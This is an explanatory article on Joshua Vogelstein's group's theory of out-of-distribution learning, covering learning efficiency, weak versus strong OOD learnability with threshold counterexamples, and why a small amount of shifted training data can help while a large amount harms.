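# Joshua Vogelstein's work toward a theory of out-of-distribution learning

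## What is out-of-distribution learning, and how does Vogelstein's group measure it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) learning is machine learning in which some or all of the training data come from a different source than the cases the learner must later handle. For example, a hospital might train a diagnostic program for its own patients partly on another hospital's records. The practice is common, but the standard theory of learning doesn't cover it, because that theory assumes that training and test examples follow the same probability distribution.

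Joshua Vogelstein, an associate professor of biomedical engineering at Johns Hopkins University, has worked with various collaborators on a theory without that assumption. Most of this work is in two papers. Ali Geisa, Jayanta Dey, Vogelstein and six others first posted *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* in September 2021 and last revised it in June 2024. The paper defines several senses in which a learner can succeed with out-of-distribution data, and its theorems concern which of these imply which others. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal, and Vogelstein's own publication list has it under technical reports, as a 2021 preprint. *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, which De Silva, Ramesh, Priebe, Chaudhari and Vogelstein presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, is about cases where a little out-of-distribution data helps but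 a lot of it harms.

### Risk, error and the shared distribution

Suppose a clinic wants to predict from a patient's temperature whether the patient has influenza. The *distribution* describes how likely different combinations of temperature and true diagnosis are among the clinic's patients. A *hypothesis* is a prediction rule, such as "influenza if the temperature is above 38.0 °C". The *loss* is the score for a single prediction, here 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The *risk* of a rule is its expected loss over the distribution, so a rule that misdiagnoses one patient in five has a risk of 0.20.

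The clinic does not know the distribution, so it gives 50 past cases to a *learner*, the procedure that turns a data set into a hypothesis. Another 50 cases would have led to another cutoff. The learner's *generalization error* is the risk of its rules, averaged over the random draw of the training data. If three equally likely data sets lead to rules with risks of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.25, the generalization error is 0.21. No rule has zero risk, since some people with a fever have something else. The lowest risk any rule could reach is the *Bayes risk*.

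When can a learner get close to the best risk? The classical answer, which goes back to Leslie Valiant in 1984, is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. Vogelstein's group restates it in *Prospective Learning* (2022). In outline, a family of distributions is PAC-learnable if one learner succeeds for every tolerance ε > 0, every failure probability δ > 0 and every distribution P in the family. To succeed, it needs some number n of independent samples from P, after which it outputs a hypothesis ĥ with

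Pr[ R(ĥ) − R* < ε ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where R(ĥ) is the risk of ĥ and R* is the best attainable risk. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The number n may grow as the two shrink.

This definition uses P both to draw the samples and to define the risk. A PAC guarantee for the clinic therefore covers training on the clinic's own cases, but not on records from a children's hospital, where fevers run higher and the best cutoff is different.

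Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from the same assumption about supervised learning but study a different problem. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a program must recognize test examples that belong to none of the classes it knows. Vogelstein's group instead studies OOD examples in the training set and asks how useful they are for learning.

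### Separating the data from the test

In the abstract of January 2022, Geisa and colleagues describe their departure from PAC learning as a small change: they drop the shared distribution. The source of the training data and the source of the test cases become separate objects. There can be any number of data sets, each with its own distribution, and any number of tasks. Each task t has its own target distribution (the authors call it the evaluation distribution), its own risk, and a weight w_t for how much the learner should care about it. The *generalized learning task* is to choose the learner f that makes the weighted sum of errors

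Σ w_t · E_t(f, S)

as small as possible, where E_t(f, S) is the generalization error on task t after f has trained on the pooled data S. Samples need not be independent. The learner may know which task each sample belongs to, or know it for some samples only, or not at all. The training and target distributions need not even be related.

If the clinic's extra records can come from any source, including one with random diagnoses, they aren't guaranteed to help. Whether they helped must be measured case by case.

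Geisa and colleagues wanted such a measure because they thought papers often offered a solution without making clear which problem it solved. By their count, nine components of a learning problem can differ between tasks, including the inputs, the risk and the distribution. Even with only two options for each, there would be 2⁹ = 512 kinds of classification problem that researchers might all call "continual learning".

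They also distrusted accuracy as a measure. A method that scores 90% after training on mixed data may have benefited from the foreign data, or it may have started from better priors (built-in assumptions that happen to suit the task) and would have scored 90% anyway. Comparing the same method with and without the foreign data can distinguish these cases, unlike comparing final accuracies between methods.

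Biology also motivated the work. Geisa and colleagues suggested that OOD learning is arguably the crux of the gap between natural intelligence and artificial general intelligence, because animals do it well both within and across lifetimes. In the 2022 abstract they wrote that biological learning still outperformed machine learning on certain OOD challenges, but they left this point out of the abstract for the June 2024 revision. The organizers of a 2021 NeurIPS workshop, *Out-of-distribution generalization and adaptation in natural and artificial intelligence*, made the stronger claim that human abilities were far beyond those of machine learning at the time. These judgements are about the systems of 2021 to 2024, and applying them to later systems would require a new comparison.

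Vogelstein's group also concedes that its framework fits animals poorly. An animal doesn't receive an explicit list of tasks or discrete samples. It also has no single error to minimize, since oxygen, calories and sleep are separate needs.

### Learning efficiency

The group's measure is *learning efficiency*:

LE(S, S′) = E(S) / E(S′).

E(S) is a learner's generalization error on a task after training on the data set S, and E(S′) is the same learner's error on the same task, with the same settings, after training on S′. Usually S′ is S plus extra data. In that case, a ratio E(S)/E(S′) above 1 means that the extra data lowered the error on average, which Vogelstein's group calls positive transfer. The group often takes the logarithm of the ratio, so that a gain is positive and a loss is negative.

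The idea comes from statistics, where the relative efficiency of two estimators is the ratio of their variances on the same data. Geisa and colleagues instead use a ratio to compare the same method on different data. Unlike the PAC definition, their ratio requires no minimum sample size, so one can compute it for a learner with five examples of the target task, or with none.

The size of the learning efficiency ratio depends on whether the Bayes risk is first subtracted from both errors. If foreign data lower a learner's error from 0.31 to 0.30, the ratio without subtraction is 0.31 / 0.30, or about 1.03, which looks like a negligible gain. But if the Bayes risk is 0.29, only 0.02 of the original error was avoidable, and the foreign data removed half of it. Subtracting the Bayes risk gives 0.02 / 0.01 = 2. Vogelstein's group permits either convention. For a single task, the choice cannot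 turn a gain into a loss, but a reported efficiency is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

Geisa and colleagues also describe learning efficiency in two ways. In their introduction it is a ratio of sample sizes, but their formal definition, theorems and experiments use a ratio of errors. The two ratios agree for estimators whose variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because halving the error then takes exactly twice the data. Many learners improve more slowly. If the avoidable error falls as 1/√n, foreign data that helps as much as doubling the sample would give an efficiency of only about 1.41.

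A learner has *forgotten* about a task if adding S′ to S makes the logarithm of the efficiency negative. If the clinic adds the children's records and its error rises from 0.21 to 0.24, the efficiency is 0.875 and its natural logarithm is about −0.13. The authors write that they had never seen a formal definition of forgetting.

Vogelstein's group averages error over all the patients the clinic may see, which can hide differences between groups of patients. The new rule might diagnose children better and adults worse, and in a clinic that treats mostly adults, the overall error would rise. The group describes this as learning locally and forgetting globally.

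### From transfer to lifelong learning

The choice of S and S′ determines what the ratio measures. Several branches of machine learning that grew up under separate names come out as special cases:

| Kind of learning | Baseline data S | Comparison data S′ |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Nothing beyond prior knowledge | The target data |
| Transfer | The target data | The target data and all other data sets |
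| Multitask, for task t | The data of task t | The data of all tasks |
| Forward, for task t | The data of task t | All data up to and including task t |
| Backward, for task t | All data up to and including task t | All data, including later tasks |

The forward and backward versions apply when tasks arrive one after another. Forward efficiency shows whether earlier tasks helped with this one, and backward efficiency whether later tasks did. Their product is the total, because the error in the middle cancels:

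E(task t) / E(up to t) × E(up to t) / E(all) = E(task t) / E(all).

A learner might have an error of 0.40 on the third of ten tasks when it trains on that task's data alone, 0.32 when it trains on data from the first three tasks, and 0.36 when it trains on data from all ten. Its forward efficiency is then 1.25, its backward efficiency about 0.89, and its total efficiency about 1.11. The total is above 1 because the learner still benefits from the other tasks, but the total alone doesn't show that adding the later tasks raised the error from 0.32 to 0.36.

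For several tasks at once, Geisa and colleagues take a weighted average of the efficiencies and say the learner has multitask learned if the average exceeds 1. Subtracting the Bayes risk from the errors before taking the ratios can change the result. Suppose the gain from 0.31 to 0.30 is combined with a loss on a second task, where the error rises from 0.10 to 0.11 and the Bayes risk is zero. With equal weights, the learner fails if the plain ratios are used, because they average 0.97, but succeeds if the Bayes risk is subtracted first, because the average is then 1.45. A stricter version of the definition avoids this problem by requiring a gain under every choice of weights, and therefore on every task.

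Vogelstein's group arranges the learning settings in a hierarchy where each generalizes the one before. Transfer learning extends in-distribution learning to foreign data, and multitask learning extends transfer learning to several targets. Meta-learning also gives weight to tasks the learner has not yet encountered. In continual learning, tasks arrive in a stream, and anything about them may change at any moment, even adversarially.

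Continual learning also limits the learner's computation. Without a limit, a learner could store every sample and retrain from scratch whenever a new one arrived. For n samples, that takes memory proportional to n and time proportional to 1 + 2 + … + n, which is of order n². Geisa and colleagues therefore require a continual learner to use memory that grows more slowly than n "and/or" time that grows more slowly than n².

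Two well-known methods fail this standard. Elastic Weight Consolidation protects the network weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and Progressive Neural Networks add a new column of units for each task. Vogelstein, Dey and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Simple Lifelong Learning Machines* that if the number of tasks grows in proportion to the data, the training time of both methods grows as n². The group's own main method passes only because of the "or" in the rule. It keeps the old data, so its memory use grows in proportion to n, and it qualifies on time alone.

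Many researchers use *lifelong learning* as a synonym for continual learning. Geisa and colleagues reserve the term for a setting in which the weight of each task and the computing budget also change during the learner's life. A task can lose weight, as when a frog no longer needs to swim like a tadpole. The computing budget grows in a juvenile phase, stays fixed in an adult phase and shrinks in old age. They knew of no algorithm that handled all this.

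### The measure in use

Vogelstein and colleagues use the term in the looser sense in their lifelong-learning paper, which they first posted in 2020, before the general theory, and published in an IEEE journal in 2025. In the published version, they define transfer as the logarithm of the error ratio, so forward and backward transfer add up to the total instead of multiplying. They acknowledge closely related measures, including Pearl's "transfer benefit ratio."

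Their method gives each new task its own encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features. Each task also has a small classifier that uses the features from all the encoders. When a new encoder is added, the program updates the old tasks' classifiers on stored data, so later data can improve performance on earlier tasks.

Vogelstein's group tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which they split into ten tasks of ten classes each. Both forward and backward transfer were positive on every task. Model Zoo was the only reference method that matched this. Progressive Neural Networks showed about as much forward transfer but no backward transfer.

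Each new task adds computing capacity as well as data, so an efficiency above 1 could reflect either. In *Simple Lifelong Learning Machines* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, the group checked this with a learner built from decision trees. On the second task, for example, they compared 20 trees, ten from each task, with 20 trees all trained on the second task. With capacity equal, forward transfer was still positive once the learner had seen enough tasks, and backward transfer did not change.

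## Can enough data from another distribution make a task learnable?

Learning efficiency compares a learner's errors at particular sample sizes. Geisa and colleagues also asked what happens when OOD data are unlimited but target data stay scarce, as when a clinic has 20 cases of its own and millions of records from elsewhere. Their main negative result is that the OOD data can make a learner reliably better than guessing without ever bringing it close to the best possible rule.

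### Weak, strong and non-uniform learnability

Suppose a learner has n target samples and m OOD samples. It outputs the hypothesis ĥ_n from the target samples alone and ĥ_{n,m} from both sets. The true distributions are unknown but belong to some family of possibilities.

The family is *weakly OOD learnable* with n target samples if some learner exists such that, for every distribution in the family and every δ > 0, there is a number M with

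Pr[ R(ĥ_{n,m}) < R(ĥ_n) ] ≥ 1 − δ whenever m ≥ M.

A single learner must work for every member of the family. Whichever member is the true one, and for any δ > 0, enough OOD data must make the learner better than it would have been without them, with probability at least 1 − δ. Only m, the amount of OOD data, grows, while n stays fixed.

The family is *strongly OOD learnable* if some learner can get as close as desired to the Bayes risk R*. For every distribution in the family, every ε > 0 and every δ > 0, there must be an M with

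Pr[ R(ĥ_{n,m}) − R* < ε ] ≥ 1 − δ whenever m ≥ M.

*Non-uniform OOD learnability* uses the same inequality but lets M depend on the true distribution. Under strong learnability, a clinic could work out in advance how many records to request, whereas under the non-uniform version the sufficient number depends on facts the clinic doesn't know. The formal definition of strong learnability leaves this difference unclear because it puts "for every distribution" before "there is an M", and that order alone allows M to vary with the distribution. However, the notation M(ε, δ) suggests that a single M is meant for the whole family.

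In learning theory, a "weak" learner is usually one that must beat a coin toss by a fixed margin, whatever the distribution of the inputs, as in *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022). Geisa and colleagues use "weak" differently, comparing the learner's risk with and without the OOD data. If its risk is 0.12 with target data alone, adding the OOD data must bring it below 0.12. As with learning efficiency, the aim is to measure only the improvement that comes from the new data.

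A learner can easily meet this benchmark without learning anything from the data. It can output a terrible rule when it has no OOD data and a fixed, decent rule when it has any. The definition requires only that some learner meet the benchmark, so this one is enough. The benchmark would be harder to meet if it compared the learner with the best one that uses only target data.

### Better than chance, but never close to perfect

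The proof that weak learnability does not imply strong learnability uses a task whose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Inputs up to a threshold z have label 0, and those above it have label 1. A rule with cutoff c is wrong exactly on the inputs between c and z, so its risk is the distance between c and z, and the Bayes risk is zero.

In all the training data, the labels switch at 0.6, but the target threshold z can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1. The learner has no target samples, a situation the authors call meta-learning. The rule that connects inputs to labels changes between training and use, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls *concept shift*.

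The learner takes the largest input with label 0 as its cutoff. As m grows, the cutoff approaches 0.6 and the risk approaches z − 0.6, which is 0.1 if z = 0.7 and 0.4 if z = 1. Without data the learner guesses at random and has a risk of 0.5, so the OOD data help for every possible target. Even when z = 1, any cutoff above 0.5 beats guessing, and a single sample between 0.5 and 0.6 guarantees such a cutoff. The chance that all m samples miss this interval is 0.9^m, so 44 samples are enough to beat guessing with a probability of more than 99%. The family is therefore weakly OOD learnable.

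The task is not strongly OOD learnable, because the training data are the same for every z and the learner cannot adapt its output to the true z. The perfect rules for z = 0.7 and z = 0.9 disagree on a fifth of all inputs, and any prediction on those inputs is wrong for one of the two targets. Any rule's risks on the two targets therefore add up to at least 0.2. At least one risk must be 0.1 or more, so no number of OOD samples can bring both below 0.01.

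Letting M depend on z doesn't help either, so weak learnability does not imply non-uniform learnability. But in OOD detection, where the task is to recognize unfamiliar test examples, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) turns several negative results into positive ones by switching from uniform to non-uniform learnability.

The threshold example proves the theorem, but it is a poor model of useful OOD data. Geisa and colleagues write that weak learnability depends on OOD data having some information about the target distribution. In this example, the OOD data carry no information about the true value of z. They look helpful only because the learner would otherwise guess at random. A learner that knew only that z lies between 0.7 and 1 could set its cutoff at 0.85 and never have a risk above 0.15, while copying 0.6 from the OOD data can lead to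 a risk of 0.4.

### Why boosting cannot close the gap

In the classical setting, weak and strong learnability are equivalent. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a weak learner can always be turned into a strong one, and Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can, using a technique called *boosting*. In its best-known form, boosting trains a first rule, gives more weight to the examples that rule misclassified, and trains a second rule on the reweighted data. After many rounds, all the rules vote. If each rule beats chance by a margin γ on its own reweighted data, the vote misclassifies at most a share e^(−2γ²T) of the training examples after T rounds. With γ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, 346 rounds are enough to eliminate training mistakes.

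Boosting improves a rule by giving more weight to the training examples it gets wrong. In the threshold example, a cutoff at 0.6 makes no training mistakes, so there is nothing to reweight. The inputs between 0.6 and z have label 1 in the training data and label 0 in the target task, and reweighting would not change their training labels. Vogelstein's group sums up the theorem as "we cannot boost" in slides also titled *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning*.

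### Gains on average and gains almost every time

Positive transfer requires only a lower error on average, but weak OOD learnability requires an improvement in almost every draw of the data. Geisa and colleagues show the difference with a second threshold task, where z = 0.8 and there are again no target samples. All the OOD data come from one source, chosen by a coin toss. On heads, their labels switch at 0.7, close to z, and on tails at 0.1, far from it.

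With plenty of data, the learner's cutoff ends up either near 0.7, with a risk of about 0.1, or near 0.1, with a risk of about 0.7. The average risk is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the learning efficiency is 1.25 and there is positive transfer. But half the time the learner does much worse than if it had ignored the data, and a larger m doesn't change the result of the toss.

The example depends on the whole data set sharing one toss. If each sample had its own toss, the largest input with label 0 would approach 0.7 every time, and the same learner would reliably have a risk of about 0.1.

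The example does not show that the task itself is not weakly OOD learnable, as Geisa and colleagues conclude, because their definition allows any learner, including one that always outputs a cutoff of 0.8 once it receives data. The example does show that one particular learner can have positive transfer without weakly learning, which is enough to prove the theorem.

### Two proofs that need an extra condition

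The same theorem states that, conversely, a learner that weakly OOD learns must have positive transfer. According to the proof, δ can be arbitrarily small, so the improvement has probability 1 and the average must improve too. But δ becomes small only as m grows. At any finite m there may be some chance of failure, and the definition doesn't limit how bad the failures or how small the gains can be.

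Suppose the target threshold is 0.8 and a learner without OOD data uses a cutoff of 0.6, for a risk of 0.2. With m OOD samples, it lowers the cutoff to 0.5 with probability 1/m and otherwise raises it by 1/m². The probability of an improvement approaches 1 as m grows, so this learner weakly OOD learns. At m = 100, it has a 99% chance of lowering its risk by 0.0001 and a 1% chance of raising it by 0.1. Its average risk therefore rises to about 0.2009, and it stays above 0.2 for every larger m.

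If losses are bounded, requiring a minimum improvement can keep rare failures from outweighing the gains on average. Slides from NeuroData, Vogelstein's laboratory, define weak OOD learning this way, requiring the risk to fall by more than some fixed ε > 0. The paper's definition has no minimum. When losses lie between 0 and 1, for example, a failure can raise the risk by at most 1, so the average risk falls if the failure probability δ is below ε / (1 + ε), which is about 4.8% for ε = 0.05. With an unbounded loss, such as squared error, rare failures could still outweigh the gains.

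The proposition that strong learnability implies weak learnability also fails when the starting rule is already optimal. Geisa and colleagues argue that a learner which performs arbitrarily well must perform better than it did at the start, but an optimal rule can't be improved. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, independent of the inputs. Every rule then has a risk of 0.5, which is also the Bayes risk. The task is strongly OOD learnable, because every learner is already optimal, but not weakly OOD learnable, because no rule beats any other.

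The proposition holds for a given distribution if the starting rule is worse than optimal. For a single M to work across a family of distributions, the room for improvement must also exceed some fixed positive amount for every distribution in the family. Neither correction affects the result that weak learnability does not imply strong learnability.

### What Geisa and colleagues left open

The paper ends with two conjectures, one of which is that non-uniform OOD learnability does not imply weak OOD learnability. The coin-toss labels are already a trivial example of this, so the interesting cases are those where the starting rule can be improved.

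The other conjecture concerns a learner with some target data, but too little. Suppose a learner needs N target samples to reach a given accuracy without OOD data. Geisa and colleagues conjecture that in some problems, a learner with fewer than N target samples can still weakly learn but can never reach that accuracy, however many OOD samples it adds. The first threshold example supports the claim that the accuracy can be unreachable. Its OOD data have the same distribution whatever z is, so a learner could generate them itself, and they cannot replace missing target samples.

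The authors also suggest that, "under certain general assumptions" they do not list, the best source of extra data is the target distribution itself. This cannot be true in general. If the threshold is 0.8 and the target distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, correctly labelled inputs from between 0.79 and 0.81 locate the threshold about 50 times more precisely than the same number from the target distribution.

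They acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that none of their theorems states when a given learner can solve a particular OOD problem. They call such theorems "of the utmost importance" for showing that the framework is useful and leave them to future work.

### Theories that give conditions

To predict success, a theory has to specify how the training and target distributions are related. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) do this in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* for learners that train on several distributions, called domains, and must then handle unseen ones. They study *features*, the numbers that a program computes from an input. A feature's *variation* is the largest difference between its distributions in any two domains, among inputs with the same label. Its *informativeness* is how well it separates the labels.

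Their condition is that informative features that are stable across the training domains must also be fairly stable elsewhere. An *expansion function* s makes "fairly" precise: a variation of v in training may grow to at most s(v) across all domains. If s(v) = 3v, for example, a variation of 0.02 may grow to at most 0.06. The function must approach zero as v does, so an informative feature that doesn't vary in training must not vary in any domain.

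Ye and colleagues then bound the gap between the worst loss over all domains and the worst loss over the training domains. For a classifier whose last step is linear, the gap is at most a constant times s(V), where V is the largest training variation of any normalized linear combination of its features. They also construct problems where the gap is at least a constant times s(V), but they measure variation differently there, so the two bounds don't determine the gap exactly.

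In one of their unlearnable cases, every training image with label 0 has a red background and every one with label 1 has a blue background, but the colours are reversed in the unseen domains. Each label's colour stays the same throughout training and then changes completely, which no expansion function allows. The threshold task fails in the same way. The feature "the input is above 0.6" separates the training labels perfectly, but if z = 0.9, a third of the inputs with label 0 also have it.

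Ye and colleagues checked their condition on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four visual styles. Among roughly two million features from thousands of trained networks, they found no valid expansion function until they excluded features with informativeness below 0.15. This check used the unseen domains, which a learner would not have in practice. A selection rule based on the theory uses only the training domains and favors networks with high validation accuracy and low variation. It raised average accuracy on unseen domains by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on three benchmarks, compared with selection by accuracy alone.

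The bounds assume that the learner's losses on the training domains are known exactly, so a clinic can't use them to work out how many records it needs. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) addresses the related question of how many training domains are needed, using a measure called the domain shattering dimension. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) has negative results for unrestricted domains, but proves that learning is possible with enough training domains if the inputs in each class follow bell-shaped distributions that have the same shape in every domain, up to scale.

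Another approach gives the learner unlabelled inputs from the target distribution and allows it to refuse the task if those inputs look too different from the training inputs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient methods of this kind for some neural networks. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a form of boosting to turn learners that refuse whole distributions into learners that refuse individual examples. It also proves that efficient learners of this type need assumptions about the training distribution, even for simple tasks. Checking unlabelled inputs would not reveal the problem in the threshold example, because the inputs are spread evenly in both training and use and only the labels differ.

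*Rural Readiness* (2026) allows no target data and sets no limit on the distance between the training sources and the target. The threshold example shows that near-perfect learning is then impossible unless something else connects the sources to the target, such as a labelling rule that holds in every domain.

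## Why can a little out-of-distribution data help and a lot of it harm?

In *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) study a case where the OOD data follow the target distribution, except that every input is shifted by the same amount. Adding these data makes the learned rule vary less from one training set to the next, but it also moves the rule away from the best one for the target. The harm outweighs the benefit once the OOD data make up enough of the training set.

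### A cutoff learned from mixed data

Suppose the readings of healthy and sick patients follow two bell curves with the same spread σ, centred at −μ and +μ. Both groups are equally common, so the best cutoff is 0. In the OOD data, both curves lie Δ higher, as if another hospital's thermometers all read slightly high. In this setting, *Fisher's linear discriminant*, a standard classifier, averages the readings in each group and puts its cutoff halfway between the two averages.

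The learner pools n target samples with m OOD samples without knowing which are which. Its average cutoff is mΔ/(n + m), because the OOD data pull it toward Δ, and the variance of the cutoff is σ²/(n + m). The expected squared distance from the best cutoff is therefore

(mΔ/(n + m))² + σ²/(n + m).

The first term is the squared bias, which grows as OOD data are added, and the second is the variance, which shrinks. For small m, the squared bias grows in proportion to m² while the variance falls in proportion to m, so the first few OOD samples add almost no squared bias.

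The effect of adding more OOD data depends on k = n(Δ/σ)², which is the squared shift divided by σ²/n, the variance of the cutoff from target data alone. If k is at most 1/2, more OOD data always lowers the squared error. If k exceeds 1/2, setting the derivative to zero shows that the squared error is lowest at m = n/(2k − 1), after which it rises. It stays below its starting value if k is at most 1. If k exceeds 1, the shift is larger than the typical error of the target-only cutoff. The squared error then returns to its starting value at m = n/(k − 1), and using more OOD data than that is worse than using none.

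The target error follows from the same two quantities. If b is the average cutoff, s² = σ² + σ²/(n + m), and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the generalization error is

½ [ Φ((b − μ)/s) + Φ((−b − μ)/s) ].

In one of the paper's main examples, n = 100, μ = 5, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.6, so k = 2.56. The formulas then give these values:

| OOD samples m | Squared bias | Variance | Squared error of the cutoff | Target error |
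|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30.94% |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 30.93% |
| 64 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 30.94% |
| 500 | 1.78 | 0.17 | 1.94 | 31.02% |
| Unlimited | 2.56 | 0 | 2.56 | 31.08% |

De Silva and colleagues mark the minimum at m = 28, where the target error is also 30.93%. The dip amounts to one fewer mistake in about 12,000 patients, whereas the eventual harm is one extra mistake in about 730.

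Most of the error is unavoidable, since the Bayes risk is 30.85%. If we subtract the Bayes risk from the error, the learning efficiency is about 1.11 at m = 24 and 0.39 with unlimited OOD data. The same learner therefore shows positive transfer at small m but not at large m. It also does not weakly OOD learn, because with unlimited OOD data it beats its target-only cutoff in only 11% of draws.

When OOD data eventually harm (k > 1), they can first reduce the squared error by less than a quarter, since its minimum is 1 − 1/(4k) times its starting value. The effect on the target error is easier to see with very few target samples. With n = 4, μ = σ = 1 and Δ = 0.6, the target error is 18.6% without OOD data and 18.1% with two OOD samples, and it approaches 20.0% as the number of OOD samples grows without bound.

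If the number of target samples n grows while the shift stays the same, k grows too and the dip shrinks toward zero. The best m approaches σ²/(2Δ²), which is about 20 samples in the main example. De Silva and colleagues point out that a dip can still occur at large n if the problem is hard enough, and they show one at n = 500 with μ = 6 and σ = 16.

### The same pattern in neural networks

De Silva and colleagues then trained small image-recognition networks on a fixed target set and a growing number of OOD images. They usually repeated each experiment ten times.

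| Experiment | Target task | OOD data | Target samples | Target error as OOD data increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated CIFAR-10 | Birds or cats | The same classes, rotated | 100 | Falls for small angles; falls, then rises for large ones |
| Blurred CIFAR-10 | Frogs or horses | The same classes, blurred | 100 | Falls for slight blur; falls, then rises for strong blur |
| Split-CIFAR10 | One of five two-class tasks | Another of the five | 100 | Falls, then rises in the three pairs shown in the main text |
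| Rotated MNIST | Ten handwritten digits | Rotated digits | 100 | Falls, then rises for larger angles |
| PACS | Dogs, elephants or horses in photos | Art, cartoons or sketches | 30 | Falls, then rises with sketches |
| DomainNet | Birds or planes in real images | Other styles, such as paintings | 50 | Similar to PACS |
| CINIC-10 | Ten classes from CIFAR-10 | The same classes from ImageNet | 100 | Falls throughout |

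In Split-CIFAR10, the two data sets don't share classes. For example, a network might have to use the same two outputs to separate birds from cats and ships from trucks. The group ran all 20 combinations of target and OOD task, and the three in the main text show a dip with two networks. In the rotation experiment, when the angle was 135°, the smaller network did worse with 50 OOD images per target image than with none.

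In CINIC-10, by contrast, adding ImageNet images kept lowering the error on CIFAR-10 images, though more slowly than adding CIFAR-10 images did. This fits the discriminant example if the shift is small compared with the uncertainty that remains with 100 target images, but De Silva and colleagues did not measure either quantity for the networks.

They also varied n for the discriminant, for digits rotated by 30° and for a DomainNet task with 40 kinds of animal. All three had a dip at small n that weakened or disappeared as n grew. The DomainNet task is hard, and its results are noisy. With five target images per class and three repetitions, the network's error was about 85%, compared with 97.5% for guessing.

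### Which remedies work?

If the OOD samples are unmarked, the usual remedies are not enough. De Silva and colleagues tried three of them with birds and cats as the target and ships and trucks as the OOD data:

- Data augmentation, which adds cropped and mirrored copies of the images, lowered the error overall, but it still rose as OOD data accumulated.
- Pre-training on 14,000 other pictures of birds and cats had the same result.
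- Tuning the training settings did not stop the rise either, even though the group tuned them on a validation set of target images only, which a learner that cannot recognize OOD samples would not have.

If the OOD samples are marked, the learner can give them less weight. The networks then minimize

α × (average target loss) + (1 − α) × (average OOD loss).

The paper uses α = 1/2 in two senses. In the discriminant example, α weights each sample, so α = 1/2 is ordinary pooling. In the network experiments, α weights the averages over the two data sets, so α = 1/2 gives both data sets the same total weight. With 100 target images and 2,000 OOD images, each target image then counts 20 times as much as an OOD image. Ordinary pooling would require α = n/(n + m), or about 0.05.

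For the discriminant, the best weighting averages a target-only cutoff and an OOD-only cutoff. In the main example with unlimited OOD data, it gives the OOD cutoff a weight of 28%. This reduces the squared error from 1.00 to 0.72, whereas pooling never gets below 0.90. With the best weights, more OOD data always helps. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (2024) has a similar result for estimating the mean of bell-shaped data. There, the best weighting beats target data alone however distant the second source is, though distant sources help less. But the best weight depends on the unknown shift, so in practice the learner needs clean target data to choose it.

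In the networks, equal weighting was enough to make the error fall as OOD data was added on PACS, and on a CIFAR-10 pair when combined with augmentation. Choosing α by trial worked better. When m was much larger than n, the group also had to draw at least half of each small batch of training images from the target, because most batches would otherwise have contained no target images.

De Silva and colleagues report that the best α was close to 1 but never exactly 1, and conclude that OOD data always brought some benefit. However, their search excluded α = 1, the setting that gives OOD data no weight, so it could not have shown that ignoring the data was best. Each search also started from the best α for the previous, smaller m, so the chosen α could not fall as m grew. The lower errors are still evidence for weighting, but α never reached 1 and never fell with m partly because of how the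 search was set up.

### Can a learner find the OOD samples itself?

In the related problem of OOD detection, the program at least has clean data to train on. Even so, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is impossible in some settings, and they give conditions under which it is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* shows that detection can be impossible even if target and OOD inputs never overlap. Detection becomes learnable if they are separated by a gap of some fixed minimum width. If the target inputs also lie within a region of limited size, the number of samples needed can be fixed in advance.

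De Silva's learners have no clean training set, and in the discriminant example the two distributions overlap everywhere. With Δ = 1.6 and σ = 10, even a detector that knew both distributions exactly and saw each patient's reading and diagnosis would identify the source correctly only 53% of the time if both sources were equally common. OOD data help most when the shift is small, which is also when it is hardest to detect from single samples. Often, though, the source is on record, as when a clinic buys another hospital's files, and the clinic can then use weights without a detector.

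### Why an established bound misses the dip

De Silva and colleagues compared their example with a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. For pooled data, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ the target error is at most

e* + 4 √[(2d log(2(n + m + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ)) / (n + m)] + (2m/(n + m)) (D/2 + λ).

Here e* is the lowest target error of any available rule, d (2 in this example) measures how flexible the set of rules is, and D measures how far apart the distributions are. The last quantity, λ, is the lowest total error that a single rule can have on the two distributions.

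With δ = 0.05, the bound in the main example is about 2.55 without OOD data, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With 24 OOD samples, the bound rises to at least 2.58, although the true error is then near its minimum. The bound rises partly because λ includes unavoidable mistakes. Even if Δ were 0 and the OOD data came from the target distribution, λ would be 0.62, and the bound would add a penalty for using those data.

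A tighter upper bound might not show the dip either, since the true error can rise and fall anywhere beneath it. In *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that, for transfer in general, showing that added data harmed a learner also requires a lower bound on its error. Another weakness of the comparison is that the 2010 bound applies to a learner that minimizes its training mistakes, while Fisher's discriminant averages readings.

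### Does more target data always help?

The paper's abstract begins with the premise that "Generalization error always improves with more in-distribution data." This is false in general. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, prove that one more sample from the target distribution can make several standard learners worse on average, and at any sample size. Their examples include linear models that minimize the squared error.

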